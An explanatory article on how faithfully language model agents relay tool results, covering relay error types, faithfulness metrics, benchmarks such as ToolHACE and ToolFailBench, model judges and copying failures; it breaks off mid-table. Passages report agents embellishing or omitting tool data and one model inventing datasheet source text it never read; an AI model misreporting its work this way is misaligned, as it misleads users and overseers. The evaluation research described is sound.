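# How faithfully language model agents relay tool outputs to users

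## From tool result to answer: what a faithful relay is

A large language model, the program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text from patterns it learned in training. Training ends on some date, so the model alone cannot supply this afternoon's air fares or a customer's bank balance. Developers therefore connect the model to tools. A tool is an outside program, such as a fare search or a database, that the model can call while answering, and the tool result is the data or text it returns. The organisation that runs the tool, such as an airline, is the tool provider. The host application is the software that runs the model, calls the tools and shows the answer to the user.

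In most of these products, the user reads only the model's wording of the tool result. The model can change a price by a few cents or leave out a condition on a ticket. A faithful relay is an answer that keeps the values, conditions and required wording the user needs from the tool result, and does not attribute to the tool anything it did not return.

### How a tool call works

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model the user's question and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments (inputs such as a city or a date). The application runs the tool, then sends the model the output in a second request. The model then writes its final answer or makes another tool call. The model never runs anything itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it emits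 a structured request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out that request, and the model receives only a description of the tool and whatever the tool returned.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the tool returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C, and the model writes that the weather in Paris today is 25C. Even this answer includes details that were not in the result. The city came from the call, and "today", which was not in the question either, probably came from the model's understanding of what the tool does.

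The result usually reaches the model as text. OpenAI tells developers to return it as a string, in any format they like, for the model to interpret. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs, describes results that can carry the same data twice, as labelled fields that ordinary code can process and as text. The text joins the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the question and the call in the model's context, which is everything the model works from when it writes.

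The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token becomes part of the fixed context for later tokens, so an early mistake can compound, as Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) point out in *The Map of Misbelief*. Unless a developer adds a mechanism that copies fields from the tool result into the answer, the model generates a price the same way it generates the words around it.

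Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, put the sequence into a compact notation. Let q be the user's question, s the developer's standing instructions and T the set of tools. The model M first picks a tool τ and writes a call c:

(τ, c) = M_call(q, s, T)

The tool returns a result z = τ(c), and the model writes the answer y:

y = M_resp(q, s, c, z)

A relay error is a fault in y relative to z, given the request q. Such errors are possible because, as the second formula shows, the tool result is only one of four inputs to the answer. The model also draws on what it learned in training.

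### Who sees what

A tool provider normally sees only the call and its own result. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host application and that the programs that supply tools should not be able to read it. This keeps one provider from seeing a user's dealings with another. It also means that an airline whose result included a legal notice cannot see whether the notice reached the user.

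The host application has access to the user's question, the tool call, the result and the model's answer. This is largely true even when the model's developer runs the tool. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and sends the host a record of what ran and what it returned.

The user usually sees only the answer. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that work through many tool calls on their own, describes the final message as the requester's only view of what the agent did. Some interfaces show more. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications display a clear visual sign whenever the model invokes a tool and show users the inputs before sending the call. But it does not specify how an application uses its model or manages the context it receives, so the host application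 determines whether users see the raw result.

### A fare search and its answer

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to find a flight. The flight-search tool in *TREK* (2026), a test of trip-planning agents, accepts a field to sort by and a number of results to return, and a tool of that sort might send back three offers, cheapest first:

- Offer A: $214.60, non-refundable
- Offer B: $238.10, one bag included
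- Offer C: $251.00, refundable

They come with the line "prices held for 20 minutes" and a notice the airline requires the assistant to show: "Fare includes taxes. Baggage fees may apply."

The assistant answers: "Your best option is offer B at $238.10, with one bag included and free seat selection. Offer A is cheaper at about $215. Taxes are included."

An answer can differ from the tool result in five ways, all of which appear in the short answer above. An altered value is a number, date, name or other piece of data that differs from what the tool returned. A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning. An omission leaves out part of the result that the user needed, and an embellishment adds a claim that the result does not support. Reordering presents the results in a different order.

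| In the tool result | In the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Offers listed A, B, C by price | B first, then A | Reordering |
| No recommendation | "Your best option" | Embellishment, if the reader takes it for the airline's view |
| Offer B: $238.10, one bag included | Same price, same bag | None |
| Nothing about seats | "free seat selection" | Embellishment |
| Offer A: $214.60 | "about $215" | Altered value |
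| Offer A costs less than offer B | "Offer A is cheaper" | Paraphrase |
| Offer A: non-refundable | Absent | Omission |
| Offer C: $251.00, refundable | Absent | Omission, if the traveller might want a refund |
| "prices held for 20 minutes" | Absent | Omission |
| "Fare includes taxes." | "Taxes are included." | Paraphrase of a required notice |
| "Baggage fees may apply." | Absent | Omission from a required notice |

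The free seat selection may well exist, but adding it is still an embellishment because the traveller will take it as part of the offer the airline returned. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the ways models produce unsupported text, notes that added material is often accurate and comes from knowledge outside the source. The tool returned no information on whether offer B is refundable, so an answer that called it either refundable or non-refundable would also be an embellishment.

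A paraphrase can misstate a tool result even when every figure is correct. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of an answer that puts an account's balance above its limit when it is really below, though all the names and numbers match the evidence. It also points out that a sound paraphrase may share no wording with its source, so word overlap, whether high or low, is a poor guide to faithfulness.

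The notice is also mandated text, meaning wording that a law, a contract or the tool provider requires the host to show, sometimes word for word. Rewording an ordinary remark as "Taxes are included" would be harmless, but doing so here would breach the airline's terms if they require the exact sentence. The missing half of the notice also matters because an answer that mentions one included bag but omits the sentence about baggage fees could leave a traveller with two bags expecting to pay nothing more.

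### Mistakes that are not relay errors

If the assistant had searched the wrong date but reported the fares accurately, the fault would lie in the call c, and the answer would still be faithful to the result. If the airline's database held an out-of-date price and the assistant reported it accurately, the answer would again be faithful, and the fault would lie in the result z. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) draw the same boundary in *ToolHACE*, a dataset of errors in tool-based answers, and study what happens after the right tool has returned accurate information. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) likewise grades an agent first on whether it made the expected calls and then on whether its answer accurately reflects what the tools returned.

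Measuring failures to call a tool separately from failures to use its result gives a clearer picture of where models fail. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that required a tool. The tool returned a value chosen to contradict what the model had probably memorised, so that answers from memory could be detected. The share of tasks on which a model never made a valid call ranged from about 12% to 28.5%. The rate of making the call but not using the returned data was below 6% for 17 of the models. The other two, both from the older Llama 3.1 family, reached 11% and 30%. A single accuracy score would have counted many failures to call the tool as relay failures.

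These low figures are only slightly reassuring for the traveller, though, because an answer could pass all of Soni's checks and still omit the word "non-refundable". The rule-based check tests for the expected value and for invented structured information, and two model judges then assess the same kinds of failure.

### Faithful is not the same as true

A relay can be faithful to its source without being true, and the reverse. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source the model received, and distinguishes it from factuality, which concerns facts about the world. Hajji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a passage that says Google was founded in 2001. A model that reads the passage and answers 1998 is factually correct but unfaithful to the passage. FaithEval, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, includes passages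 that contradict common knowledge and marks an answer correct when it follows the passage. Models often answered from common knowledge instead.

An assistant can report a figure that looks wrong without endorsing it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, has graders check whether the agent distinguishes "the tool returned X" from "X is confirmed to be true". For example, if a tool gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, the assistant can report that as the tool's figure and add that the founding is generally dated to 1998. This keeps the tool's value, shows what the assistant added and warns the user. Silently replacing 2001 with 1998 would hide the conflict, and with live data such as fares, the model's memory will often be less reliable than the tool. Likewise, when a tool returns nothing usable, a faithful answer reports the failure.

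Researchers disagree about whether leaving something out is unfaithful. *ParaAgent* (2026), a method for training agents to call several tools at once, uses a model judge (a language model that grades another model's answer) to give separate verdicts on faithfulness, on completeness and correctness, and on whether the tools returned enough evidence. Under the judge's instructions, a wrong tool result "may still be reported faithfully as returned", and omissions do not lower the faithfulness verdict. This is sensible for training, since it separates two faults that may need different corrections, but it gives odd results for users. The instructions also require a claim to keep its "material qualifiers". If an answer gives the price of offer A without saying that the ticket is non-refundable, one can argue either that it has dropped a qualifier or that it has merely omitted a fact. A traveller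 who buys the ticket and cannot cancel it is equally misled in both cases, which is the reason to count omissions of facts the user needs as failures of the relay.

### Why word-for-word repetition is not the goal

An assistant could avoid nearly all of these changes by pasting the tool result into the chat. That would be tolerable for three fares but not for sixty in a data format, because people use assistants to get a selection in plain language.

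Jiang and colleagues found that agents often answer in terms the requester has no way to understand. They collected 480 replies from eight models on research and business projects, and counted a reply as failed if the requester could not interpret it from what they had already seen, if it was in the wrong language, or if it did not answer the request. Of the 480 replies, 258 (54%) failed, and 222 of those contained at least one expression that depended on material the requester had never seen. One reply reported that a setting called "reader_size: 70B" had been ignored and cited a paper as "R07", both names from the agent's own work. The failure rate was 40% after one or two rounds of tool calls and 70% after three or more.

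A model did the grading, and it agreed with the majority of five human annotators about as well as a single annotator did. The projects were also far longer than a fare search, so the percentages do not apply to fare searches. The mechanism still applies, because an airline's internal fare code, copied exactly, is accurate but meaningless to most travellers.

Replies can be made clearer without becoming less accurate. When Jiang and colleagues gave the models explicit requirements for the reply, the failure rate fell from 52% to 43%, and factual errors and omissions also fell.

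How closely the wording must follow the result therefore depends partly on the type of content. A price needs its exact digits and currency if the traveller is about to pay, but "about $215" is fine for someone who wants a rough idea of the trip's cost. The agent can reword a condition as long as it preserves the effect and keeps the condition attached to the right offer, so "you can't get your money back on offer A" is a good version of "non-refundable". Mandated text may have to be repeated word for word. If the tool had returned a description of the cabin, the agent could shorten it to a phrase or leave it out.

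Whether a relay is faithful depends just as much on the user's question. If a traveller had asked for the cheapest fare they could cancel, the assistant could answer "Offer C, $251.00, refundable" and leave out offers A and B, but it would still need to add the 20-minute hold and the notice. The assistant's actual answer would be useless to that traveller because it omits the only fare the tool marked as refundable.

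## How faithful relay is measured

The assistant in the fare example rounded a price, invented a seat benefit, dropped three warnings and listed the more expensive offer first. Researchers use several measures of faithfulness, each of which detects only some of these changes.

### Five measures, applied to the fare answer

Exact match is the strictest measure. It compares a piece of the answer, y, with the matching piece of the tool result, z:

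exact match = 1 if y and z are identical character for character, otherwise 0

Exact match suits text that a host must show word for word. The assistant reworded one sentence of the airline's notice and dropped the other, so the notice scores 0. It would also score 0 if the assistant had copied both sentences but left out the final full stop, so exact match is a poor test of anything the assistant is free to reword.

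Field fidelity checks each piece of data separately and takes the average:

field fidelity = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Here n is the number of fields, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer's value for field i matches the tool result under a stated rule, and 0 otherwise. The tool returned three prices. If the rule requires every digit, only offer B's $238.10 matches, and the score is 1 of 3. If the rule allows rounding to the nearest dollar, "about $215" also matches offer A's $214.60, and the score is 2 of 3. Offer C's price is missing from the answer, so it fails under both rules. An evaluator who checked only the prices in the answer would leave out offer C and get 1 of 2 or 2 of 2. The evaluator must also match each price to its offer, because an answer that swapped the prices of A and B would contain two correct numbers but get both fields wrong.

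Support starts from the answer and works back to the tool result:

support = factual claims in the answer that the tool result supports / all factual claims in the answer

The fare answer makes five factual claims: offer B costs $238.10, it includes one bag, it includes free seat selection, offer A is cheaper at about $215, and taxes are included. The tool result supports all of them except the seat selection, so the support score is 4 of 5. The score depends somewhat on how finely the evaluator divides the sentences. If the evaluator counts "cheaper" and "about $215" as separate claims, the score is 5 of 6. If the evaluator instead counts "your best option" as a sixth claim, about the airline's own view, the score is 4 of 6.

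Coverage runs the other way, from the tool result to the answer:

coverage = needed items that reach the user / all needed items in the tool result

The traveller needed three warnings: offer A is non-refundable, the prices hold for 20 minutes, and baggage fees may apply. None of them reached the traveller, so coverage of the warnings is 0 of 3. Somebody has to decide which items were needed, and that choice changes the score a good deal. If the list also included the three prices and the statement about taxes, the same answer would score 3 of 7, counting rounded prices as correct.

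For order, a standard choice is Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares two rankings pair by pair:

tau = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

In this formula, n is the number of items that appear in both rankings, P is the number of pairs in the same order and Q is the number of pairs in the opposite order. Tau is 1 when the order is identical and −1 when it is fully reversed. The fare answer shows two offers in reverse order. They make one pair, so tau is (0 − 1) / 1 = −1. With two items, tau can only be 1 or −1, so this extreme value reflects a single reversed pair. If the assistant had added offer C at the end, tau would have been (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

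### Why a support score hides omissions

Support is probably the most natural way to test for invented content, and on its own it rewards an assistant for saying less. Four versions of the fare answer show the problem:

| Answer | Claims supported | Prices matching exactly | Warnings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| The original without the seat claim | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
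| "Offer B costs $238.10." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| The original plus all three warnings | 7 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A developer who chose among these answers by support alone would prefer the one-line answer to the last one, which includes every warning. The seat claim is a real fault, but a traveller is still much better off with the last answer.

One weakness of the faithfulness verdict in *ParaAgent* is that it disregards omissions. The judge counts each distinct material claim once, and a claim passes only if the tool results support its entity, source, date, value, relationship, status and qualifiers. But an answer with no tool-derived claims passes automatically, so an assistant that replied "I can't help with that" after a successful fare search would count as faithful. The judge's separate completeness verdict would fail that reply, so readers need both verdicts.

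Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the two kinds of fault together. Their checker model compares a reply with the record of the agent's work. It lists statements that the record contradicts or does not contain, lists key results that the reply leaves out, and reports the total. If the checker treated the three warnings as key results, the original fare answer would have four faults, the one-liner three and the last version one. The total still gives equal weight to an invented seat benefit and a missing "non-refundable", though the omission could cost the traveller the whole fare.

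### ToolHACE: which errors occur and which ones detectors find

Ivanov and colleagues published ToolHACE in October 2026 to test software that detects relay errors. It divides answers into five classes. A "correct" answer is faithful to the tool result and fully addresses the question. "Answer mismatch" means the answer contradicts a value in the result, while "overgeneration" and "undergeneration" correspond to embellishment and omission. "Missing tool" covers answers that offer or claim an action no available tool can perform, such as booking a restaurant when the assistant can only look up the weather.

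The dataset starts from ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 tool-use dialogues. Ivanov and colleagues usually made one defined edit to a good example, so that the edit itself marked the error. They avoided asking a model to write a wrong answer from scratch, because that makes the error hard to locate and changes the style as well. Often they edited the tool result and left the answer unchanged. In one example, a user asks to convert a colour code, and the answer correctly gives the red, green and blue values as 184, 147 and 115. Replacing the tool's values with 95, 72 and 54 makes the answer a mismatch. Deleting the red and blue values from the tool result instead leaves two numbers in the answer unsupported, which makes it an overgeneration.

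To create missing-tool errors, a model appended a sentence about a tool the assistant did not have. To create omissions, a model wrote an answer that sounded complete but left out something relevant. Its instructions usefully limit omissions to "needed" information. If the user asks for the temperature, the answer may leave out the coordinates and timestamp, but if the user asks for all upcoming events, leaving out half of them counts as an omission.

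The resulting dataset has 48,741 samples, 37,135 for training and 11,606 for testing. Three model judges reviewed the test examples, and the researchers kept the 90.6% on which at least two judges confirmed the labels. Ten people then checked 500 samples. They agreed with the labels for 97% of correct answers and omissions, 96% of mismatches, 93% of overgenerations and 90% of missing-tool errors.

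The researchers also found shortcuts that would have let a detector succeed without comparing the answer with the tool result. Of the missing-tool examples, 99% ended with an offer beginning "Would you like". Answers with added content were consistently long, and answers with omissions were short. The researchers rewrote the endings and added correct examples with the same surface features.

To see which errors occur naturally, Ivanov and colleagues had four small open models answer questions from 2,500 of the dialogues, which produced 9,163 usable answers. Two model judges looked for faults, and GPT-4o reviewed every answer that both had flagged and a sample of those on which they disagreed. The table shows the mix of errors in the 2,155 answers judged faulty. It also shows F1 scores for detection on the ToolHACE test set. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are right with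 the share of faults it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. The unaided judges, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6, worked from instructions alone. The trained detector is a small Qwen model that learned from ToolHACE's training examples.

| Class | Share of errors in real answers | F1, unaided judges | F1, best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergeneration (omission) | 32.7% | 37.8 to 58.1 | 93.3 |
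| Overgeneration | 29.8% | 67.9 to 70.8 | 96.4 |
| Missing tool | 23.3% | 59.2 to 59.6 | 94.8 |
| Answer mismatch | 14.2% | 54.7 to 55.8 | 92.8 |

Omission is the largest single class and one of the harder ones for an unaided judge to detect. However, the instructions for judging real answers defined a missing-tool error as factual content not grounded in the tool result, which is close to overgeneration. Together those two classes make up 53.1% of the errors, so added content was more common than omission. But the judges saw only the first 2,500 characters of each tool result, so they could not notice when an answer left out something after that point. Each answer also received only one main label, which hides cases such as the fare answer, which contains both an embellishment and several omissions.

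The trained detectors scored above 90 on test examples made in much the same way as their training examples. When the same two Qwen models were trained on three other datasets of unsupported text instead, their F1 on omission in ToolHACE fell to between 6.8 and 41.2. A host would therefore have little reason to trust a detector trained on document summaries, for example, to check whether an agent relays fares faithfully.

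Finding the exact words at fault is harder than detecting that a fault exists. Ivanov and colleagues counted a marked passage as correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least 75%, measured as the text the two passages share divided by all the text covered by either. The best trained detector averaged 78.95 on this test, while the unaided judges averaged between 65.5 and 67.8. Adding worked examples to the judges' instructions changed their averages by no more than two points. The test leaves out omissions, since a missing warning has no words to mark.

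### ToolFailBench: separating the call from the relay

Soni published ToolFailBench in July 2026. It gives every answer to a tool-required task one of four labels. "Tool-skip" means that the model made no valid call, "result-ignore" that it called the tool but did not use the data, and "output-fabrication" that it added invented structured information such as a date or status field. The remaining label is for correct behaviour, and its share of the tasks is the clean tool-use rate:

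clean tool-use rate = tasks with the expected call and proper use of its result / all tool-required tasks

Grok-4.3, the best of the 19 models, called the tool and used its result cleanly on 86.33% of tasks. It skipped the tool on 11.80%, ignored the result on 1.74% and fabricated output on 0.13%, so most of its failures came before the relay. When it did call the tool, it used the result cleanly about 98% of the time, compared with about 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model. This second rate is the better measure of relay alone, because the headline rate also depends on how often a model calls the tool.

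Failures to use the result also varied by subject. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that plausible stock prices and company values from training may compete with the tool's figures. The measurement may also account for part of the gap. These rates come from the rule-based check alone, which can fail a correct answer that words the value differently, and financial figures are easy to reformat or round. Across all the models, the average clean-use rate was 71.05% with the rule alone and 75.02% when two model judges voted alongside it. The judges outvoted the rule in 8.4% of cases.

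### What a text search misses

The τ-bench family, which the AI company Sierra launched in June 2024, tests whole customer-service conversations rather than single answers, as the benchmarks described so far do. A model plays the customer, and the agent has to look up records, follow a written policy and change a simulated database. According to Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a re-implementation of the second version, airline, retail and telecom tasks may also require the agent to relay certain information to the user.

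In practice, checking this requirement can mean searching for a piece of text. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed the benchmark's verdicts on 112 conversations. In one, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent answered $708, the correct sum of $402 and $306. The benchmark failed the conversation because the final message did not contain "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling. The tool calls and the final state of the database were all correct. The experts disagreed with 11 verdicts, in which the benchmark had failed eight good conversations and passed three bad ones.

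Even with the right target, a text search is a weak test of relay. A search for "refundable" would correctly fail the original fare answer, but it would pass both an answer that called offer A refundable and one that called it non-refundable, because "non-refundable" contains "refundable". A search for "238.10" would succeed even if the assistant attached that price to offer C. No search for expected text would find the invented free seat selection, because the evaluator would have to know in advance what the assistant was going to invent.

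Other tasks in the family do not test what the agent tells the user. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), success on telecom tasks depends only on the final state of the simulated world. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* corrected a range of faulty tasks after outside audits. It also added a banking domain, where success depends on whether the agent made the right changes to the database. This can confirm that a bank card is frozen, but an agent could freeze the right card, tell the customer it had frozen a different one, and still pass.

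Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to close this gap with what they call procedure-aware evaluation, which examines how an agent reached the outcome as well as the outcome itself. One of its tests is data faithfulness:

data faithfulness = 1 if, at every turn t, the data in the agent's message ⊆ the tool results received up to t, otherwise 0

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". A single invented detail gives the whole conversation a score of 0, so the fare answer fails because of the seat selection. If the assistant removed that phrase and the grader accepted the rounded price, the score would be 1 even with all three warnings missing, because the test doesn't check whether the message contains the results. A second test, question fulfilment, checks whether the agent answered each direct question or explained why it had not. This catches some omissions,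 but it would miss the missing refund information because our traveller never asked about refunds.

Cao and colleagues applied the full set of tests to GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 in the airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation. The violations include broken company policies and ignored customer preferences, so these figures are not rates of relay error. GPT-5 also judged the conversations, including its own. Still, a high success rate on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the agent told the customer the truth.

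### The right value from an unread source

An answer can also match the source without coming from it. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a service at the chipmaker Infineon that uses models to extract figures from datasheets for electronic components. Their fidelity check compared the value, units and operating conditions with the datasheet. During testing, one Qwen model passed this check on every item without making any tool calls, so it had never opened a datasheet. The values were right, but the model had invented the source text it supplied with them.

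The cause was a setting that forced the model's answer into a fixed data format. With the other models, the setting applied only to the final answer. On the server that ran Qwen, it applied from the first token and blocked the token that begins a tool call, so the model answered in that format without reading anything. A person found the problem while looking through a log of tool calls.

Ye and Lin then wrote two simple rules to find such cases automatically. One flags a run that passes the fidelity check without ever navigating the document. The other flags a run that navigates the document but never uses the text search or table extraction needed for a second look. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 ordinary runs and caught all 50 planted faults. Ye and Lin acknowledge that the second result is weaker than it looks, because they created the faults by withholding the tools that the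 rules check for.

In another, harder test, the tools worked but returned either nothing or the contents of the wrong datasheet. In 100 such runs, the models gave eight answers, all wrong. Six were faithful readings of the wrong document. Neither rule can detect these errors, because the models had made all the expected calls.

This problem is less pressing for live fares than for datasheets, because a model is unlikely to guess $238.10 from memory. It matters more for facts that seldom change, such as an airline's usual baggage allowance. An assistant could give the right allowance from memory for months, and a fidelity score would not detect the problem until the airline changed the allowance. Test values like Soni's, which contradict what the model has probably memorised, can expose the problem before release. In a live service, checking the log of calls is the easier safeguard.

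### How far to trust a model judge

Measuring support and coverage requires interpreting language, and when there are thousands of answers, another model usually does this. The evidence on how well models do it is mixed. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on records of agents at work, some with a planted fault. The faults included unsupported plans and badly formed tool calls, as well as results that the agent misread, omitted or distorted. The best accuracy was 72.36% in English and 64.55% in Chinese. A judge that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 50%, because that answer earned half credit. Newer models may do better, but a host should measure their accuracy before relying on them.

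Judges can also be inconsistent. LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of agents that use many tools, has a model write grading criteria for each task and then grade the agent against them. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same 95 tasks 23 times with the same agent, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this spread came from changes in the agent's behaviour, but the criteria also changed between runs, so the same answer could pass in one run and fail in another.

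Agreement between judges is some evidence that their verdicts are reliable. In ToolFailBench, the two model judges had an average kappa of 0.773, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Each agreed less with the rule-based check, at 0.649 and 0.664, as would be expected if the judges recognise correct paraphrases that the rule rejects. Soni cautions, however, that the judges may share blind spots. For example, if both overlook a missing baggage warning, they will agree even though both are wrong.

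One remedy is to use a model as judge only for what code cannot check. In Tool-Veritas, a benchmark built by Vaghasiya and colleagues, code first checks everything it can, such as whether a calendar entry now exists. A model then judges the remaining qualities, but it cannot overturn a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of human experts in 401 of 420 cases (95%) and were too strict in the other 19. Agreement on the four existing benchmarks in the same study ranged from 69% to 90%, but the tasks and models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

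The same split between code and a model judge would suit the fare answer. Code can compare the three prices, search for the exact notice and compute the order of the offers. The judge would then only have to decide whether "you can't get your money back on offer A" conveys "non-refundable", and whether the answer includes anything the result doesn't support, such as free seat selection.

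## Why models miscopy numbers and text, and how decoding can enforce exact copies

A standard language model has no copy command, so when an assistant repeats "$214.60" from a tool result, it has to predict each token. This usually works for one short price, but it fails more often on long lists and repetitive text because of how models keep their place in the text they are copying.

### How a model copies

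A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Some of the units that do this, called attention heads, specialise in copying. An induction head finds an earlier place where the most recent tokens also occurred, and predicts the token that followed them there. If the answer so far ends with "Offer B: $", the head finds the only match in the tool result, where the text continues with 238.10. Training text repeats itself often, which gives models many chances to learn copying. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60% of the tokens in one popular training collection had already appeared earlier in the same stretch of roughly 4,000 tokens.

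Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, explain that matching works on random text because a few tokens are enough to identify one place. Repetition removes that advantage. Suppose a hotel tool returns six nightly rates:

120, 120, 135, 120, 120, 180

Once the model has copied the first two rates, its output ends with "120, 120". That pair occurs twice in the source, followed once by 135 and once by 180. A model that matches only the last two rates cannot tell which comes next. If it picks 180, it may well stop, since nothing follows 180 in the source, and the traveller gets only three rates for a six-night stay, all of them from the tool's output. Matching further back would resolve the ambiguity here, but a longer list can contain longer repeats.

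A model can instead copy by position, working out that the next item is the third, for example, and fetching the third item from the source. This method is correct for any text, but Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that it is awkward for a transformer, the design behind most current language models. If the source has n tokens and b tokens separate it from the copy, each copied token sits n + b places after its original, so the distance the model has to look back changes with the length of the source. A fixed distance is much easier to learn because of the model's positional encoding, which represents how far apart tokens are.

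Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and any of several common positional encodings cannot copy every string of zeros and ones up to five tokens long. Two layers are enough in principle, and commercial models have many more, so their design does not rule out copying by position. The proofs therefore suggest that copying errors come from training, which seems to leave models with a mixture of the two methods.

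### Copy tests on frontier models

Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on two kinds of copying in June 2026 and published the results in July.

In the binary task, models had to make an exact copy of a string that used only two symbols. Some strings were 95% one symbol and 5% the other. Others were nested, built by starting with one symbol and repeatedly adding a random symbol followed by a copy of everything before it, so 0 might grow into 010 and then 0100010. Each model received 50 nested strings in each of five length bands, which ranged from 128 to 4,095 symbols.

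The Python task is closer to tool use. The model received a comma-separated list of 200, 300, 400 or 500 sensor readings, each with two decimal places, and had to return the same numbers as a Python list. The readings repeated in a cycle of two to ten values. Any wrong, missing or extra number counted as a failure.

All five models failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, though the inputs fit easily within their context windows. Every model's accuracy fell as length increased, often to well below 50%.

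To isolate repetition, the researchers took a block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters, repeated it until the string was 1,000 letters long, and then flipped each letter with a set probability p. With blocks of m letters, the expected share of blocks that survive intact is

(1 − p)ᵐ

For example, with four-letter blocks and a 2% chance of flipping each letter, about 92% of the blocks stay unchanged, compared with about 41% at a 20% chance. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus all copied less accurately as more blocks stayed unchanged, at all four block lengths. A person would probably find the more regular string easier to copy, since it has fewer exceptions to track.

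These tests are weak evidence of how well models copy the average tool result, because Wen and colleagues deliberately chose strings full of repeats. They also turned off extended reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it low for Gemini, so the models may do better with more reasoning. Developers have released newer models since June, but Guo and colleagues reported a similar pattern in October 2026. Frontier models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but on strings with long runs of one letter they often stopped early or kept going past the end. In one condition the runs averaged about 100 letters, and in another the whole string was one letter repeated.

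The fares in the example should be fairly easy to copy correctly, because the three offers have different prices and conditions, which give the model plenty to match on. Errors are more likely with a calendar of nightly rates, an hourly forecast or a seat map, which can have hundreds of entries that repeat the same few values, much like the sensor lists.

### What positional encoding explains

Outside researchers can't inspect the attention heads of GPT-5.5 or Gemini, so Wen and colleagues trained and inspected small transformers that used RoPE, the positional encoding in most leading language models. In the first layer of a two-layer model, some attention went to the markers around the source string, which could help the model work out its position. Other attention followed the matching pattern of an induction head. In one string that the model miscopied, the second layer's attention was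 split between the correct token and nearby wrong tokens at regular intervals.

That is direct evidence that a small model mixes methods. Whether frontier models do the same is still conjecture, but it fits both of their weaknesses, since copying by position would become less accurate as strings get longer, and copying by matching would become less accurate as they get more repetitive.

A further experiment changed the positional encoding and kept the rest of the model the same. The new version, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column, and starts a new row at each line break. If the source is on one line and the copy on the next, each token and its original share a column whatever the length of the text. The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters both ways, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on lopsided binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens:

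| Length of test string | Copied exactly, standard RoPE | Copied exactly, 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2K | 26.8% | 100% |
| 4K | 0% | 92.0% |
| 8K | 0% | 61.8% |

Positional encoding therefore greatly affects how well models copy text longer than they saw in training, at least at this scale. The models with 2D-RoPE did about as well as the others on common-sense tests. Their advantage in copying depends on line breaks and largely disappeared when another character separated the source from the copy, although a version that learned its own rows and columns still copied well in that case.

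Guo and colleagues offer a different explanation for failures to stop. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small addition to a large total can vanish in rounding. A calculator that keeps three significant digits will give 1,000 + 1 = 1,000, no matter how many times 1 is added. Guo and colleagues proved that something similar happens in transformers with certain positional encodings when the computer adds up attention one token at a time. Past some length, another repeat of the same token doesn't change the next prediction, so a model that is still copying it has no signal to stop. Small models with RoPE also failed on long runs in their experiments, but the proof doesn't cover RoPE, so rounding may not have been the reason.

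### Copying data into code

Repetition cannot be the only cause, because models also lose their place in lists with no repeats. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. In one batch, the model had to write Python code that assigned each number to its own variable. In the other, it also had to add the numbers up. The models included gpt-oss, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek systems. The researchers ran their own copies, with about 100 runs per model at each length in each batch.

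A program then searched the generated code for every number, character for character:

| Numbers in the list | Average share found, all models | Runs with every number | Average share found, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.46% | 909 of 2,200 | 100% |
| 300 | 15.65% | 0 of 2,200 | 73.90% |
| 500 | 7.12% | 0 of 2,200 | 35.87% |

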